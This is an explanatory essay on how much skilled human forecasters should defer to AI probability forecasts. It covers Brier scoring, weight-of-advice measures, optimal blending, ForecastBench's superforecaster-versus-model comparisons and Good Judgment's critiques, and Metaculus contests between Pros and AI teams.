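# Whether skilled human forecasters defer to AI forecasts

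## Deference to a forecast and how it is measured

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of estimating the probability of future events by reading and reasoning about them. Intelligence analysts and economists do it at work, and many other people do it as a pastime on public websites that keep score. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it too. Given a question in ordinary English, a model (or a system built on one) returns a probability. These AI forecasts differ from those of older statistical models, which extrapolate from past data, and the term "machine forecast" covers both. A person defers to another forecast when seeing it causes them to move their own towards it.

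Suppose Ana, who forecasts in her spare time, is estimating in January the chance that the Bank of England will lower its policy rate before 1 April. She reads the minutes of the last meeting and the inflation figures and settles on 30%. A forecasting website then shows her an AI forecast of 70%, and she submits 40%. She evidently deferred a little. It is harder to tell whether she should have moved further or not at all, and that depends on how good the two forecasts are.

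Ana's 30% means that about three in ten of the events to which she gives that probability should happen, so a rate cut in March would not by itself show that she was wrong. Only a series of questions can show that, and each one has to resolve, meaning that somebody checks what happened by the deadline and declares the answer yes or no. On GJ Open, a public forecasting site, staff normally rely on credible press reports or a data source named in the question, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. They ignore later revisions of official figures and can void a question when the facts remain unclear.

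### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. If the Bank does cut, Ana's first forecast scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, the AI forecast scores 0.09, and her final forecast scores 0.36. If it does not cut, the three scores are 0.09, 0.49 and 0.16.

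Brier scores are reported on two scales that are easy to confuse. The older one comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors over every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so the worst possible score was 2. GJ Open still uses this scale. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.18 on it (0.3² for "yes" plus 0.3² for "no") and 0.09 on the newer scale, which runs from 0 to 1. For yes/no questions, the older score is always double the newer one. Readers can tell which scale a study used from the score for always answering 50%, which is 0.50 on the older scale and 0.25 on the newer. There is also a percentage version in which higher is better. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the one now used on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed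 guess.

Squaring the error looks arbitrary, but it has a useful property. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q. On the 0 to 1 scale her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Overstating or understating her confidence worsens her expected score. Brier wanted this property because meteorologists of the time could improve their scores under other systems by hedging.

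The second term, p(1 − p), is uncertainty that remains even when a forecaster is honest, and it makes Brier scores hard to compare across different sets of questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores about 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, which looks better. A score of 0.10 on one set of questions may therefore represent less skill than 0.15 on another. Comparisons between people and machines are reliable only on the same questions, and preferably on the same days, since forecasting gets easier as a deadline nears. GJ Open handles this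 by scoring each forecaster daily and subtracting the median score of everyone who had a forecast on the question that day.

### Estimate, advice, revised estimate

What Ana went through is more or less the standard laboratory procedure for studying advice, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A "judge" gives an estimate, receives an "advisor's" estimate, and then gives a revised one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used it to compare how people treat the same number when it carries the label of an algorithm and when it carries the label of a person. The three numbers yield the weight of advice:

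weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

For Ana this is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way from her first forecast to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she copied it. Her final forecast is a weighted average of the advice and her first forecast, 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, and most of the theory treats it this way. According to Logg and colleagues' reading of earlier work, people typically give advice from one other person a weight of 0.30 to 0.35.

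Researchers need Ana's recorded first estimate to tell whether she deferred to the AI. If they had only her final forecasts, and these were close to the AI's, she might have read the same news and reached the same numbers alone. Human forecasts might also have influenced the AI's, since Paleka and colleagues point out that language models can pick them up from training data or web searches. Their example is a public betting question on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on which people had been posting probabilities and reasons since May 2023. A model that agrees with the crowd on such a question may have found the crowd's forecast.

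Even with a first estimate on record, some of the movement may have another cause. People who look at a question a second time sometimes change their minds unprompted. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, are careful on this point. Their participants' forecasts became more accurate after the advice appeared, but the experiment had no group that revised without advice, so the two authors do not credit the advice with the whole gain. (Other experiments skip the first estimate altogether and infer the weight by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not.)

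### Where the ratio misbehaves

The weight can fall below 0 or above 1. If Ana had reacted against the AI forecast and gone down to 20%, her weight would be −0.25; if she had overshot to 80%, it would be 1.25. Researchers usually truncate such values, recording anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports that they make up less than 5% of cases in the experiments it reviews, and it truncates them too. Some researchers exclude these cases instead. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* excluded 3% of cases for this reason. Either choice is harmless when the cases are few and random. But truncation gives a person who distrusts the AI enough to move away from its forecast the same weight as someone who ignored it. If experienced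 forecasters move away more often than novices, their average weight comes out too high.

A worse problem is that the ratio's denominator, the gap between the advice and the first estimate, can be zero or close to it. When the two are equal, the ratio is undefined, and keeping the estimate can't be distinguished from adopting the advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* excluded 4.64% of its observations for this reason. When the two are merely close, trivial revisions can change the ratio a lot. Had the AI forecast been 32%, a shift by Ana from 30% to 35% would count as a weight of 2.5, and a shift from 30% to 29% as −0.5.

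People also respond differently to advice that is close to their own estimate. Schultze and colleagues asked 27 students to estimate the distances between European capitals, then showed them advice that a computer had actually generated by moving each student's estimate up or down by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, students left their estimate unchanged about 80% of the time. The weight they gave the advice rose steeply as it got further from their estimate, then slowly declined. Yet students became more confident after seeing advice close to their own estimate, so they had used it as confirmation, even though the formula gives advice a weight of zero when the estimate doesn't change.

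This matters when comparing skilled and unskilled forecasters. If the AI forecast is good, skilled people's first estimates will tend to be closer to it than unskilled people's. If the students' habit carries over from kilometres to probabilities, the skilled group will leave their estimates unchanged more often and give the advice less weight on average, even if they are no more sceptical of AI. A study can guard against this by comparing skilled and unskilled people whose first estimates were equally far from the AI forecast.

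How researchers average the ratios can matter more than how they clean them. Suppose a forecaster sees two AI forecasts, one 5 points from her own number and one 50 points away. She ignores the first and moves 30 points towards the second, so her weights are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.30. Fitting a single weight to both revisions by least squares gives 0.59, because this method weights each ratio by the squared distance between her forecast and the AI's. Both figures are valid, but the average describes her typical response to a question, while the least-squares figure describes how she responds when she and the AI are far apart.

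Liu and Sinchaisri's data show the same gap. Their 69 participants played city managers forecasting things like the number of applications for a municipal grant, with advice labelled as coming from an official AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert (the researchers had set all the numbers beforehand). Least squares gives the official AI system a weight of 0.65 and the human expert 0.55, while the average of ratios gives them 0.38 and 0.44, which reverses their order. By either method, the differences between sources are small enough to be noise. Truncation and the exclusion of close advice barely changed the averages. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend replacing the ratio with weights from a regression that allows for differences between people. That seems right for new studies, though most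 of the existing evidence is reported as ratios.

The average weight may also not describe any individual forecaster. A mean of 0.25 could come from a group in which everyone moves a quarter of the way towards the advice, or from one in which a quarter of the members copy it and the rest ignore it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three studies of advice-taking and found that the weights in all three clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Their model therefore has two stages. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and the second stage explains the weight chosen by those who compromise. The distinction matters in practice for deference to AI, because the same average could mean that everyone moves slightly towards the same model or that a quarter of the crowd have stopped forecasting for themselves.

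### How much deference would be right

Whether Ana's weight of 0.25 was good depends on how close it was to the weight that would have made her forecasts most accurate, which can be calculated over a set of questions. Let h be the human forecast, m the machine forecast and y the outcome, 1 or 0. The human error is h − y and the machine error is m − y. Let Bh be the mean of the squared human errors, which is the human's Brier score on the 0 to 1 scale, and let Bm be the machine's. Let C be the mean product of the two errors. C is large when human and machine tend to miss on the same questions and in the same direction.

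If the person always gives the machine a weight w, her error on each question is (1 − w)(h − y) + w(m − y). Squaring and averaging gives the Brier score of the blend:

B(w) = (1 − w)²Bh + w²Bm + 2w(1 − w)C

This is a parabola in w. Setting its slope to zero gives −2(1 − w)Bh + 2wBm + 2(1 − 2w)C = 0, and solving for w gives

w = (Bh − C) / (Bh + Bm − 2C).

The denominator is the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. Unless the forecasts are always equal, it is positive and the solution is a minimum.

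If a person has a Brier score of 0.10, a machine has 0.15, and C = 0.08, the best weight on the machine's forecast is 0.02 / 0.09, or 0.22. Giving some weight to a clearly inferior machine helps because its errors are not quite the same as the person's. The gain is small, since the blend scores 0.096 against 0.100 for the person alone. Equal weights would score 0.1025, slightly worse than the person alone. If the machine is as good as the person, the best weight is 0.5, and it rises quickly if the machine is even slightly better.

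| Machine's Brier score | Best weight on the machine | Score of the best blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.096 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.087 |
| 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.080 |

(The human score is 0.10 and C is 0.08 throughout.)

In the last row, the person has nothing to add on average, so copying the AI forecast is the best fixed policy, even for someone careful and capable. The best weight on the AI forecast can also be written as ½ + (Bh − Bm) / 2D, where D is the mean squared gap between the two forecasts. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is one half, however much their errors overlap. A given difference in accuracy moves the weight further from one half when the two forecasts are usually close together. The familiar laboratory benchmark of 50%, which Logg and colleagues cite for advice from one randomly chosen person, is the case of equal accuracy. The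 Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that 50% may also be about right for some of the best human forecasters facing the best AI systems, though its human figures rest on forecasts last collected in 2024.

The formula requires known outcomes, so a forecaster can only estimate her best weight from past questions, and the machine may have changed since then. It also gives one weight for all questions. A forecaster who can tell which questions the machine handles badly can do better than any fixed weight by ignoring the machine on those questions and trusting it on the rest.

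### Heavy deference and uncritical deference

A weight of 0.7 is heavy, but no single weight can show whether deference is uncritical. Deference is uncritical when a person gives a forecast heavy weight and does not reduce it when the forecast is poor, so a test needs forecasts of at least two levels of quality. Suppose two people each give half the weight to a machine as accurate as they are, which is ideal. The machine's score then worsens from 0.10 to 0.15, while C stays at 0.08. One person cuts the weight to 0.2 and scores 0.096. The other keeps it at 0.5 and scores 0.1025. A researcher who saw only their weights before the machine got worse could not have told them apart.

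Research on other kinds of AI assistance has a similar standard. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as relying on AI advice when it helps and not when it doesn't. Many studies in that field count how often people switch to the AI's answer, which works when each answer is right or wrong but less well for probabilities. If the Bank of England leaves its rate alone, the AI forecast of 70% was not necessarily bad advice, since events given 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. Judging forecasts by how single questions turned out would mostly measure luck. A sound test either uses forecasts that researchers have deliberately made worse or compares AI systems whose accuracy differs over many questions.

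*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested deference on reasoning questions rather than forecasts. Participants answered 30 two-option questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot with a good record and one with a bad record. Trust started high in both cases and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors.

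Forecasters are closer to the second situation, because Ana will not learn until April whether the AI forecast helped her in January. But participants in this experiment had little chance of spotting bad advice from its content, because a trial group of students had averaged 47% on the same questions, slightly worse than coin-tossing. A person who knows how central banks behave may notice, without feedback, that a forecast of 70% rests on a misread date. An experiment with skilled forecasters is needed to find out whether they can do this and whether they bother to.

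### Three meanings of expertise

Some studies select skilled forecasters by occupation. Logg and colleagues recruited national security professionals who regularly make forecasts as part of their job. Such people have domain knowledge and professional habits, and perhaps a professional's confidence, but they may not be unusually accurate. Unless someone has measured their accuracy, Bh in the formula is unknown, and so is the right amount of deference.

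Other studies define skill by measured accuracy. The best-known group selected this way is the superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a multi-year research project on crowd forecasting, and later its successor company chose them for top accuracy. GJ Open lists the requirements as "elite accuracy", good comments and collegiality. This is the definition that fits the formula, but it requires a long record. Over a few dozen questions, a bold guesser can beat a careful forecaster. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted that he shaped his answers to maximise his chance of coming first rather than to make each one as accurate as possible.

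A looser approach treats everyone on a skilled platform as an expert. The usual example is Metaculus, a website where users forecast public questions and their forecasts are published in combined form. The combined forecast can be very accurate even when many of the users are average or new, so a finding about "Metaculus forecasters" describes people of mixed skill and experience. If veterans ignored an AI forecast and newcomers copied it, the platform as a whole would show moderate deference even though neither group deferred moderately.

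## Superforecasters, the public and language models on ForecastBench

How far a person should move towards an AI forecast depends on which is more accurate, and ForecastBench scores both human and AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, calls it the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every model. Two years later, the Institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of the best AI systems from that of superforecasters.

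### Questions and forecasters

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains only questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. It has two kinds of question. Market questions come from four sites where people already forecast or bet: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether the Cavendish banana will account for less than half of world banana exports before 2035. Software generates dataset questions by filling in templates with public data, such as share prices, Wikipedia tables and counts of protests. One example is whether the French town of Abbeville will be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast. Forecasters answer each dataset question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The two kinds of question count equally towards the overall score,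 and a new set of questions comes out every two weeks.

The human forecasts all come from one round in July 2024, for which the researchers drew 200 questions. They recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for survey volunteers, and gave each an hour to answer 20 questions. They also recruited 39 superforecasters, who each had nine days to answer 20 questions. The superforecasters worked alone for about the first half of that time, and then could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and forecast on extra questions. Each question received an average of 49 forecasts from the public and eight from superforecasters, and Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast.

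The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, the public's had 0.121, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. Superforecasters did significantly better than both (p < 0.001). Claude did better than the public on dataset questions (0.138 against 0.153) but worse on market questions (0.107 against 0.089), although its prompt included the crowd forecast from the question's source site. The best model without that forecast scored 0.136 overall. Many market questions were still open when these scores were calculated, and the researchers scored those against the site's latest crowd forecast, so the 2024 results partly measure agreement with a human crowd.

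### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters of 2024 never answered the questions that newer models face, so the two groups' raw Brier scores are not comparable. To make them comparable, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger announced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score in *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on that question.

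For market questions, ForecastBench uses the market's own squared error as the estimate of difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, shows how this affects the superforecasters' score. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. On these they scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173 for the superforecasters. ForecastBench subtracts that lead from the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, to give them an adjusted score of 0.0596. It does the same calculation for an AI system on that system's own questions, so the comparison is between their leads over the market.

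Dataset questions have no market price. Here the Institute fits a statistical model in which

score = forecaster's average error + question's difficulty + chance,

and estimates each question's difficulty from how everyone who answered it did. Models that took part in several rounds provide the link between them. Suppose superforecasters beat model A by 0.02 on the questions of 2024, and a newer model B beats model A by 0.02 on later ones. The method then rates B and the superforecasters as equals, though they have no question in common. This works only if model A was as good in the later round as in the earlier one, and a language model's knowledge goes out of date. The Institute therefore stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. The link from 2024 to the present then has to pass through several models, and each step adds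 some error.

According to Dominus, the Institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill was known. The adjusted scores produced rankings that correlated 0.91 with the true ones, against 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. This supports the arithmetic, but a simulation can't show whether the accuracy of the real benchmarks stayed constant. For instance, if prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by 0.017 is harder now than it was for the superforecasters, and the comparison favors the superforecasters.

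### From a clear lead to likely parity

In the first adjusted results, in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The public median had fallen to 22nd place from second, behind superforecasters, a year earlier. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put the remaining gap at 0.017 in January 2026, when they opened the benchmark to outside teams.

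In March the leaderboard changed its scale to the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) gave superforecasters 70.6% and the best two AI systems 67.9%. The projected date for parity had slipped to spring 2027. The paper also said that the new index always rewards honest reporting, as the Brier score does, but Kučinskas and colleagues later withdrew that claim.

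On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The top system was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. AI systems had caught up on dataset questions in May, and Cassi AI's system now ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too. The Institute considered this more significant because market questions often call for judgement about one-off events.

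| Date of report | Questions | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All, unadjusted | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | All, adjusted | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | All, adjusted | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| April 2026 | Market only, adjusted | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| August 2026 | Market only, adjusted | 0.060 | 0.055 |

The superforecasters' scores differ between rows even though their forecasts are the same. The pool of resolved market questions became harder on average between April and August, which raised everyone's adjusted score, so scores are comparable only within a row.

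The Institute bases its case for parity on significance tests. It reports p = 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of samples. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the Institute could not rule out equal accuracy.

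That is weaker than showing that they are equal. With only five questions, a test might well fail to distinguish a superforecaster from someone who always answers 50%. To demonstrate equality, researchers would have to choose a difference too small to matter, say 0.01, and show that the true difference is very probably smaller than that. There is too little data to do this. Dominus gives 95% intervals for how far each beat the market price: 0.002 to 0.035 for superforecasters and 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi. The two answered different questions, so their errors can be treated as independent. A rough calculation then puts the true difference on market questions between 0.02 in the superforecasters' favour and 0.03 in Cassi's. The gap of January 2026 would fit inside that range.

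This is a lot of uncertainty for someone deciding how much to defer. If the human and AI forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the best weight on the AI forecast is a half if their Brier scores are equal, about three quarters if the AI's score is better by 0.02, and about a quarter if it is worse by 0.02.

By August, ForecastBench had hundreds of entries, so the top score will also usually reflect some luck. The superforecasters' score, by contrast, is a median of about eight people per question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 announcement objected that it is unfair to compare one model with a crowd, because the median of a crowd is typically more accurate than any one member. This objection applies less to the July result, because Cassi's system also combines several models. But the comparison with a median matters a good deal for deference, because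 an AI system that equals the median of eight superforecasters is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone, and she should probably give it more than half the weight.

The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace much of this extrapolation with a direct comparison, but no results had appeared by early December. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on 19 November after conversations with people at the Institute, nevertheless treats it as settled that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. On Metaculus, where people and AI systems answer the same questions, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a small human lead, well within what chance could produce.

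An earlier claim of parity avoided the problem of different questions by running an AI system, *AIA Forecaster*, on old ones. It scored 0.108 on two rounds that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. In such a test, a system that searches the web may find the answer. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system's developers measured such leaks in 1.65% of search results.

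### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the successor company of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, companies and charities, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with language models. It also knows better than any other organisation how superforecasters normally work. It has responded sharply to ForecastBench, and some of its criticisms are right.

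Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity report, criticizes the comparison of steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The Institute lists the same caveat and concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because it makes a long extrapolation necessary, since people's unaided skill probably changes little in two years. A new round of human forecasts will shorten the extrapolation, but superforecasters may now be using language models themselves, a difficulty Bastani and colleagues touched on in 2025. Unless the Institute forbids or at least records this, the new human score will partly reflect AI forecasts and will be a poorer measure of how accurate people are before they see any advice.

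The superforecasters spent roughly the second half of the nine days sharing and discussing their forecasts, so Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, is not quite right to say that they did not work in teams. The July reply's description, "largely alone, with minimal updating", is closer. Good Judgment normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question and lets them revise as news arrives. It also cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams beat individuals. A full team would therefore probably have scored better than 0.096, though nobody knows by how much.

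The superforecasters were also under time pressure that language models do not face. They had nine days to answer 20 questions, but each dataset question required eight probabilities. By Dominus's count, 90 of the 200 questions were market questions, so a typical set of 20 required nearly a hundred numbers. A superforecaster who would normally spend an evening on one question could not do so here.

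Good Judgment's remaining objection is to the questions themselves. Half of the score comes from dataset questions, on which a system that can look up long data series in seconds has an advantage. The templates for these questions are now public, so developers can practise on them, while the superforecasters in 2024 had not seen them before. The Institute agrees about the advantage, which is why it emphasised Cassi's lead on market questions. But Good Judgment replies that many market questions are "dataset questions in market clothing", such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and they often want a distribution over several outcomes, whereas ForecastBench asks yes-or-no questions.

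Good Judgment's strongest objection is to the questions, because it would still apply after a new round of human forecasts. The Institute plans to update the dataset questions and add questions about ranges of values, which would partly address this objection.

In a survey the Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters thought this would mean little. One remarked that with enough AI entries, some would eventually pass the human mark by chance.

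### Models that follow the market

Some of an AI system's accuracy on market questions may come from people. ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets models see the market's forecast, usually from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found in October 2025 that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. It gave the exact market forecast on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the market forecast was half a percentage point. This was enough to make it the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

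Dominus measured how much seeing the market price helps language models. The Institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. They typically scored 51.5% on the Brier Index without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9%, so the models' adjustments mostly made the forecasts slightly worse. In August 2026, about three quarters of all leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying the price.

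Cassi's system scored 76.6%, which was better than that, so it was not merely copying the market. A copier who looked up a fresh price on the day of the deadline would have scored 72.3%. The system does use market prices, though. When its own forecast differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it, and in January this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters, who scored 75.6%, could see the same prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The best humans and the best machine both seem to have started from a human crowd's forecast and improved on it a little, though neither lead over the market is statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of entries that Dominus tested.

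Good Judgment emphasizes a test by the *Financial Times* on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper's AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s, while the AI's forecast dipped below 90% before rising again. The Fed did cut rates. But it holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions, and being surer than the market about an event that then happens is weak evidence of better judgement.

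Suppose Ana gives a Bank of England rate cut a 30% chance, while a betting market gives it 68% and an AI gives it 70%. If the AI started from the market price, the two forecasts are closer to one source than two, and by moving towards the AI she is mostly moving towards other people. That can still be a good idea, because market prices are fairly accurate. But when no market covers a question, the AI has no price to start from, and its record on ForecastBench's market questions may lead her to trust it too much.

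## Professionals, the community and AI systems on Metaculus

ForecastBench compares current AI systems with people who answered different questions in 2024. On Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions within days of each other, so nobody has to estimate how much harder one set was than the other. The results still depend a good deal on which people and which AI systems take part.

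The most skilled people are the Pro Forecasters. Metaculus pays them to forecast and chooses them for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The community is everyone who forecasts there, from veterans to new members. The AI systems, or "bots", range from an ordinary language model with a standard prompt to elaborate systems that startups and hobbyists built.

Metaculus also combines forecasts, and a combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it. Suppose three users give an event 40%, 60% and 80%. If it happens, their Brier scores average 0.19, while their median forecast of 60% scores better, at 0.16. If it doesn't, they average 0.39 and the median scores 0.36. The community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus's peer score measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than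 others on the same question, with 0 as the average. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, the community prediction averages 14.8 and has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. An AI system slightly less accurate than the community prediction may therefore still be better than most individual users.

### Lu's study and its expert score

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 language models on 464 yes/no questions that Metaculus had asked between July and December 2024. One was whether Tesla's shares would close at $230 or more on 30 September. For each question, the models received 30 news article summaries of a few sentences each from a service called AskNews. Lu ran every model five times per question and took the median forecast. The answers came an average of 38 days later.

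OpenAI's o3 did best on the main set of 334 questions, with a Brier score of 0.1352. GPT-4.1 scored 0.1542, Claude 3.6 Sonnet 0.1810 and GPT-4o 0.1883. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.2743, which is worse than always answering 50%. When Lu gave o3 the same news summaries but asked it to write a film script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event afterwards, its score worsened to 0.1985.

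Lu collected the articles for the main set after the questions had resolved and filtered them by date, so some could still have contained hints of the outcome. For the other 130 questions, Lu collected articles on the day each question opened. On these, o3 scored 0.1375, about the same as on the main set, so leaks probably did not help it much.

The paper's claim that the best models "ostensibly surpass the human crowd" is weakly supported. Lu had no crowd forecasts for these questions, so Lu used two scores from other papers, 0.149 from Halawi and colleagues and 0.121 from ForecastBench's first round. The o3 score falls between them. Lu acknowledges that scores from different question sets are not directly comparable.

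The expert comparison has a more serious problem. Metaculus hired ten expert forecasters to answer some of the same questions, and Lu reports that they scored 0.0225, about six times better than o3. But the paper's table lists 0.0225 as the experts' median score and 0.1573 as their mean.

| | Questions | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, main set | 157 | 0.1573 | 0.0225 |
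| o3, main set | 334 | 0.1352 | not given |
| Experts, later set | 41 | 0.1222 | 0.0196 |
| o3, later set | 130 | 0.1375 | not given |

The word "median" is also used for the models' scores, but those are averages. Lu took the median of a model's five forecasts on each question, scored it, and averaged the scores over all questions. The experts' 0.0225 is almost certainly the middle score in a list of 157 questions. It equals 0.15², the score for missing by 15 percentage points, and the later set's 0.0196 equals 0.14². The paper also gives expert medians for seven subject categories. In all five categories with an odd number of questions, the median is the square of a whole percentage, as a middle score would be, whereas an average over many questions would rarely be one.

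A few large misses may not change a forecaster's median score across questions. Suppose she gives ten events a 15% chance each and one of them happens. Nine of her Brier scores are 0.0225 and the tenth is 0.7225, so her median is 0.0225 and her mean is 0.0925. Her median would be the same if she had been certain and wrong on four of the ten, including the one that happened, and had kept the other six at 15%.

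o3's mean score is better than the experts' by 0.022 on the main set, while the experts' is better by 0.015 on the later set. Judging by Lu's standard errors, chance would typically produce a gap about as large as the first, and the second is smaller still. The experts also answered fewer than half of the questions, and those questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. Settling the matter would require rescoring o3 on exactly the questions the experts answered. Until then, the study gives no good reason to think the experts were more or less accurate than o3.

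This changes how much a person should defer to the model. The formula for the best weight implies that a person who really scored 0.0225 should give a model that scored 0.1352 at most a seventh of the weight, however little their errors overlapped. A person who scored 0.1573 on the same questions should give the model more than half the weight.

### Five contests between Pros and AI teams

Lu's questions came from contests that Metaculus runs between people and AI systems, and Metaculus's own analysis compares the two sides only on questions that both answered. There are about 100 of these per contest. It combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast and those of the best AI systems into another. The head-to-head score, which is a peer score with just two competitors, is

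100 × ln(AI team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. If the Pros say 80% and the AI team says 70%, the AI team scores −13 if the event happens and +41 if it does not.

| Contest | AI team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
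| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about four fifths of the probability that the Pros gave it. The Pros clearly won three of the first four contests. The AI teams probably weren't getting worse, although the scores make it look that way. The 2024 contests had only yes/no questions, and the 2025 contests added numerical and multiple-choice questions, on which Metaculus says the Pros tend to have a larger lead. On yes/no questions alone, the AI team scored −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025. The intervals are also wide enough that the true score could have been about −15 throughout.

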